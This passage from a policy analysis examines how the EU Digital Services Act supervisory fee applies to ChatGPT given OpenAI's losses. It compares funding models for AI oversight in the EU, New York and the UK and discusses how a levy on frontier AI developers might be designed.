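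ChatGPT's coefficient could rise. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the declared user figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, a "slice" of the whole. Every further 10 million users would add 0.2 to the coefficient. The Commission publishes the declared figures without endorsing the method behind them, and for the 2023 fees it used its own estimates instead.

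Rijo expects the extra duties to start at the end of December 2026, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027. The difference hardly affects the fee, because if the duties start on 31 December, ChatGPT counts for only one day of 2026 under the Commission's delegated act. The Commission would set the fee for 2027, ChatGPT's first full year, by the end of November 2027, and the cap would depend on OpenAI's profit for 2026.

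OpenAI's latest full-year result is a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from Where's Your Ed At, first revealed the audited documents behind these figures. Part of the net loss came from OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, but the operating loss alone was $20.92 billion. In 2026, OpenAI had adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

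A loss reduces the cap to zero, so OpenAI will owe nothing for 2026 and almost certainly nothing for 2027, as long as it sends the Commission its accounts.

Even without the cap, ChatGPT's share would be small. TikTok reportedly paid €3.9 million in 2023, and its declared user number gives a U of 2.6. If TikTok was below its cap, ChatGPT, with a U of 3.2, would have paid about €4.8 million in that round. OpenAI would need a yearly profit of about €9.6 billion before the Commission could charge that much under the cap.

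The Commission will move ChatGPT's unpaid share to the providers that are still below their caps. Designating ChatGPT raises those providers' bills only by the cost of supervising ChatGPT, because they would have covered the rest of the supervision costs anyway. The Commission does not publish how much it spends on supervising ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's main establishment in the EU is OpenAI Ireland Limited. If the courts in the pending cases based the fee cap on the subsidiary's profit instead of the group's, and the Irish company made a profit, OpenAI could owe a small fee despite the group's losses.

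Otherwise the exemption could last into the next decade. Investor documents described by Fortune (2025) projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030. A first profit in 2030 would lead to a first fee in 2031. This date is very uncertain, since the same documents projected a 2025 net loss of $9 billion, less than a quarter of the actual loss.

### How other laws pay for oversight

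The DSA fee pays only for supervision under the DSA. The EU's rules for AI models are in a separate law, the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. The EU budget pays for that office. Amendments from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, require "adequate resources" for it but leave the amount to the yearly budget procedure.

The sums are modest. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for those amendments, estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. The Commission's DSA staff cost an average of about €153,000 each in 2025. At that rate, 53 staff would cost about €8 million a year.

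The amendments also provide for two charges on companies, neither of which is a yearly fee:

- A provider that applies to the Commission for a third-party assessment of a high-risk AI system pays for the testing.
- When a company breaks the rules, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in that case, including staff.

Companies that comply do not pay the second charge, which is how CCIA Europe wanted the DSA fee to work. But the AI Office has to hire staff and investigate before it can recover any money. Both charges concern AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, while the Commission supervises the underlying models under a different article. Neither charge would therefore fund checks on how a developer manages the risks of a frontier model.

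ChatGPT comes under both laws. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that are designated services or form part of one (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under Recital 32 of the amendments, the examination of such systems starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires. The supervisory fee will therefore probably pay for some of the EU's oversight of ChatGPT as an AI system, with the money coming from companies such as Google rather than OpenAI.

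New York has come closest to a levy on frontier developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also pay a "pro rata assessment" towards the cost of administering the disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The assessment has a narrower purpose than the DSA fee, which also covers investigations and enforcement.

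Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, charges online services according to their worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of their business. Providers owe the fee once that revenue reaches £250 million, unless less than £10 million of it comes from the UK. Loss-making providers are not exempt, so a company in OpenAI's position could owe Ofcom a fee while owing the Commission nothing.

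The EU funds enforcement of its Digital Markets Act from its general budget rather than a supervisory fee, even though the act covers several of the same companies as the DSA.

| Law | Who pays for oversight | What determines a company's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Profitable providers of designated services | Users, with a cap based on profit |
| EU AI Act | EU budget, plus companies that break the rules or need an assessment | Cost of the individual case |
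| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A pro rata share of the cost of administering disclosure |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online services above a revenue threshold | Worldwide revenue from regulated services |
| EU Digital Markets Act | EU budget | No fee |

### What a levy should measure

Neither the lawmakers who passed the DSA nor the General Court considered a levy on AI development, so any lessons from the fee for such a levy, including the design suggestions below, are inferences.

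**Users.** User numbers suit the DSA because it deals mainly with the spread of content, where harm grows with reach. They are a poor measure of a frontier model's risks. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is dangerous even with few users, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no outside users. User numbers can also miss large developers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, but ChatGPT was the only AI chatbot that the Commission had designated by the end of August.

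**Revenue.** Companies already report revenue, but they don't all count it the same way. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina notes. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100, while OpenAI might record $80. A levy on reported revenue would charge Anthropic a quarter more than OpenAI for the same sale, so the law would need its own definition of revenue.

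**Profit.** Definitions matter even more here, because whether a company made a profit can depend on which costs the measure leaves out. For the same quarter, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a better guide to the model's capabilities than its number of users. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But developers hold the records of training compute, and a regulator has no easy equivalent of the app and web data that the Commission bought to estimate user numbers. A charge per calculation would also lead to disputes over whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

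A compute threshold is easier to apply than a charge per calculation, because the regulator only needs to know whether a developer is above it. The most workable levy would probably use a compute threshold to decide who pays and a legally defined measure of revenue to decide how much. This would cover a developer with few direct users, and a small error in counting compute would rarely change a bill.

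### Developers that make a loss

The DSA's profit cap would work badly for a levy on AI developers alone. Suppose such a levy had to raise €50 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the first two made a loss for the year. Only Google would have to pay, up to a cap of about €28 million based on Alphabet's 2022 profit. Nobody would owe the other €22 million. Alphabet earns more now, but the regulator's budget would still depend on one company's profits.

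The Commission's defence of the cap, that it reflects providers' ability to pay, is weak for OpenAI. The €4.8 million share estimated above is about 0.03% of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. If the DSA capped the fee at 0.05% of revenue instead of profit, the Commission could have charged OpenAI up to $6.5 million based on its 2025 revenue, enough to cover the estimated share.

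A revenue threshold could protect start-ups without exempting the largest loss-making developers. The law could also set a minimum fee so that every developer above the threshold helps pay for its own supervision.

### What the law itself should settle

The General Court ruled that the counting method belongs in a delegated act. That ruling interprets one EU law and does not bind legislatures outside the EU, and EU lawmakers could arrange a new fee differently. But under any proportional levy, each company's bill would depend on how the regulator measures the base, so companies would have good reason to challenge both the measurement and the regulator's power to choose the method.

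Lawmakers could avoid much of this by specifying in the law who pays, what the levy measures, which costs it covers, whose profit or revenue counts, and who makes up a shortfall. A general rule that the law expressly calls for could set out the detailed counting method. The regulator would then only have to enter new data each year. Clearer wording in the DSA on group profit and redistribution would have removed two of the main arguments in the Meta and TikTok cases.

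New York's law gives the department considerable freedom. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking and enforcement authority as "broad". "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the department could base developers' shares on revenue or computing power, or make them equal. A developer that disliked the department's choice could not rely on the EU judgment, but it could make a similar argument under New York law, that the legislature had not authorized the department to make that choice.

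### Paying during a court case

The DSA fee has kept funding the Commission through almost three years of litigation, partly because the General Court chose to leave the payments in place. A court elsewhere might order an immediate refund.

A refund could hurt an AI regulator badly, since there are so few frontier developers. If five developers paid equal shares of the levy, one successful challenge could cost the regulator a fifth of its yearly income. A levy law could require companies to pay while a case is pending and let the regulator correct any error on the next bill. It could also give companies interest on overpayments, which they do not receive on surpluses under the DSA.

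### Supervision or independent research

Frontier AI needs research as well as supervision, including research on how to make models reliably do what their developers intend. Article 43(2) of the DSA does not list grants for independent research among the fee's purposes. The Commission can use the fee to buy studies that help it supervise designated services, but it would struggle to justify using it for grants for general AI safety research.

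A levy for such research would therefore need a separate purpose in law. Ideally, a body other than the regulator would choose the projects, because researchers may need to criticise the regulator's tests. In New York, an assessment that covers only the cost of administering disclosure would not pay for research grants either.

A research levy in the EU might also need a different legal basis. The AI Act and its amendments are based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council legislate by majority but excludes tax measures. EU tax laws generally need every member state's agreement. A fee that only covers a regulator's costs fits Article 114 fairly easily, but a charge that raises money for research looks more like a tax, so a company could challenge it and a single government might be able to block it.

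A levy set as a percentage of revenue also brings in more as the industry grows, whereas a cost-recovery fee is based on what the regulator needs. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $130 million, roughly twice what the Commission expects to spend on all its fee-funded DSA work in 2027.

### Arguments for and against a levy

The heads of two AI companies have proposed charges far larger than the DSA fee, though neither charge would fund supervision. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% of revenue from AI model sales in Europe, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. The money would go to a European fund for culture and content. Mensch's plan would treat competitors equally because foreign developers would pay too, and companies would owe the levy even if they made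 a loss.

Mistral also has an interest in the plan because it would give AI companies more legal certainty in copyright disputes. A safety levy would offer developers no such benefit, so Mensch's support for the plan does not imply that he would support a safety levy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. He was responding to the risk that AI will put many people out of work while AI companies grow rich. That risk is a reason for a tax that grows with the industry, but not for spending the money on supervision.

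The DSA lawmakers' reason for charging the largest services is more relevant to supervision, and it applies at least as well to frontier AI. A few companies build frontier models, and a regulator needs costly technical expertise to examine them. Without a levy, taxpayers pay for that expertise.

CCIA Europe's objection that careful companies pay for the failings of others would also apply to an AI levy. But a regulator needs experts before anything goes wrong, and it cannot know in advance which developers will break the rules. Lawmakers could partly meet the objection by charging all large developers for routine monitoring and also charging those that break the rules for the investigations into them, as the AI Act already allows for AI systems.

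Economists and industry groups also warn that such charges discourage investment. Robert Atkinson, then president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) that taxing automation would slow the growth of productivity and wages. This objection is serious for a large tax on AI revenue but weak for a supervisory fee on the DSA's scale. The €58.5 million that the Commission expects to spend in 2027 is less than half a percent of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, and many companies would share the cost.

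A regulator might also go easy on the companies that fund it. The risk is smaller if the law makes payment compulsory and a company cannot reduce its bill by cooperating or threatening to sue. But a developer could still threaten to withdraw its products, which would leave the others to pay its share. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by having the public budget cover the gap for a year or two.
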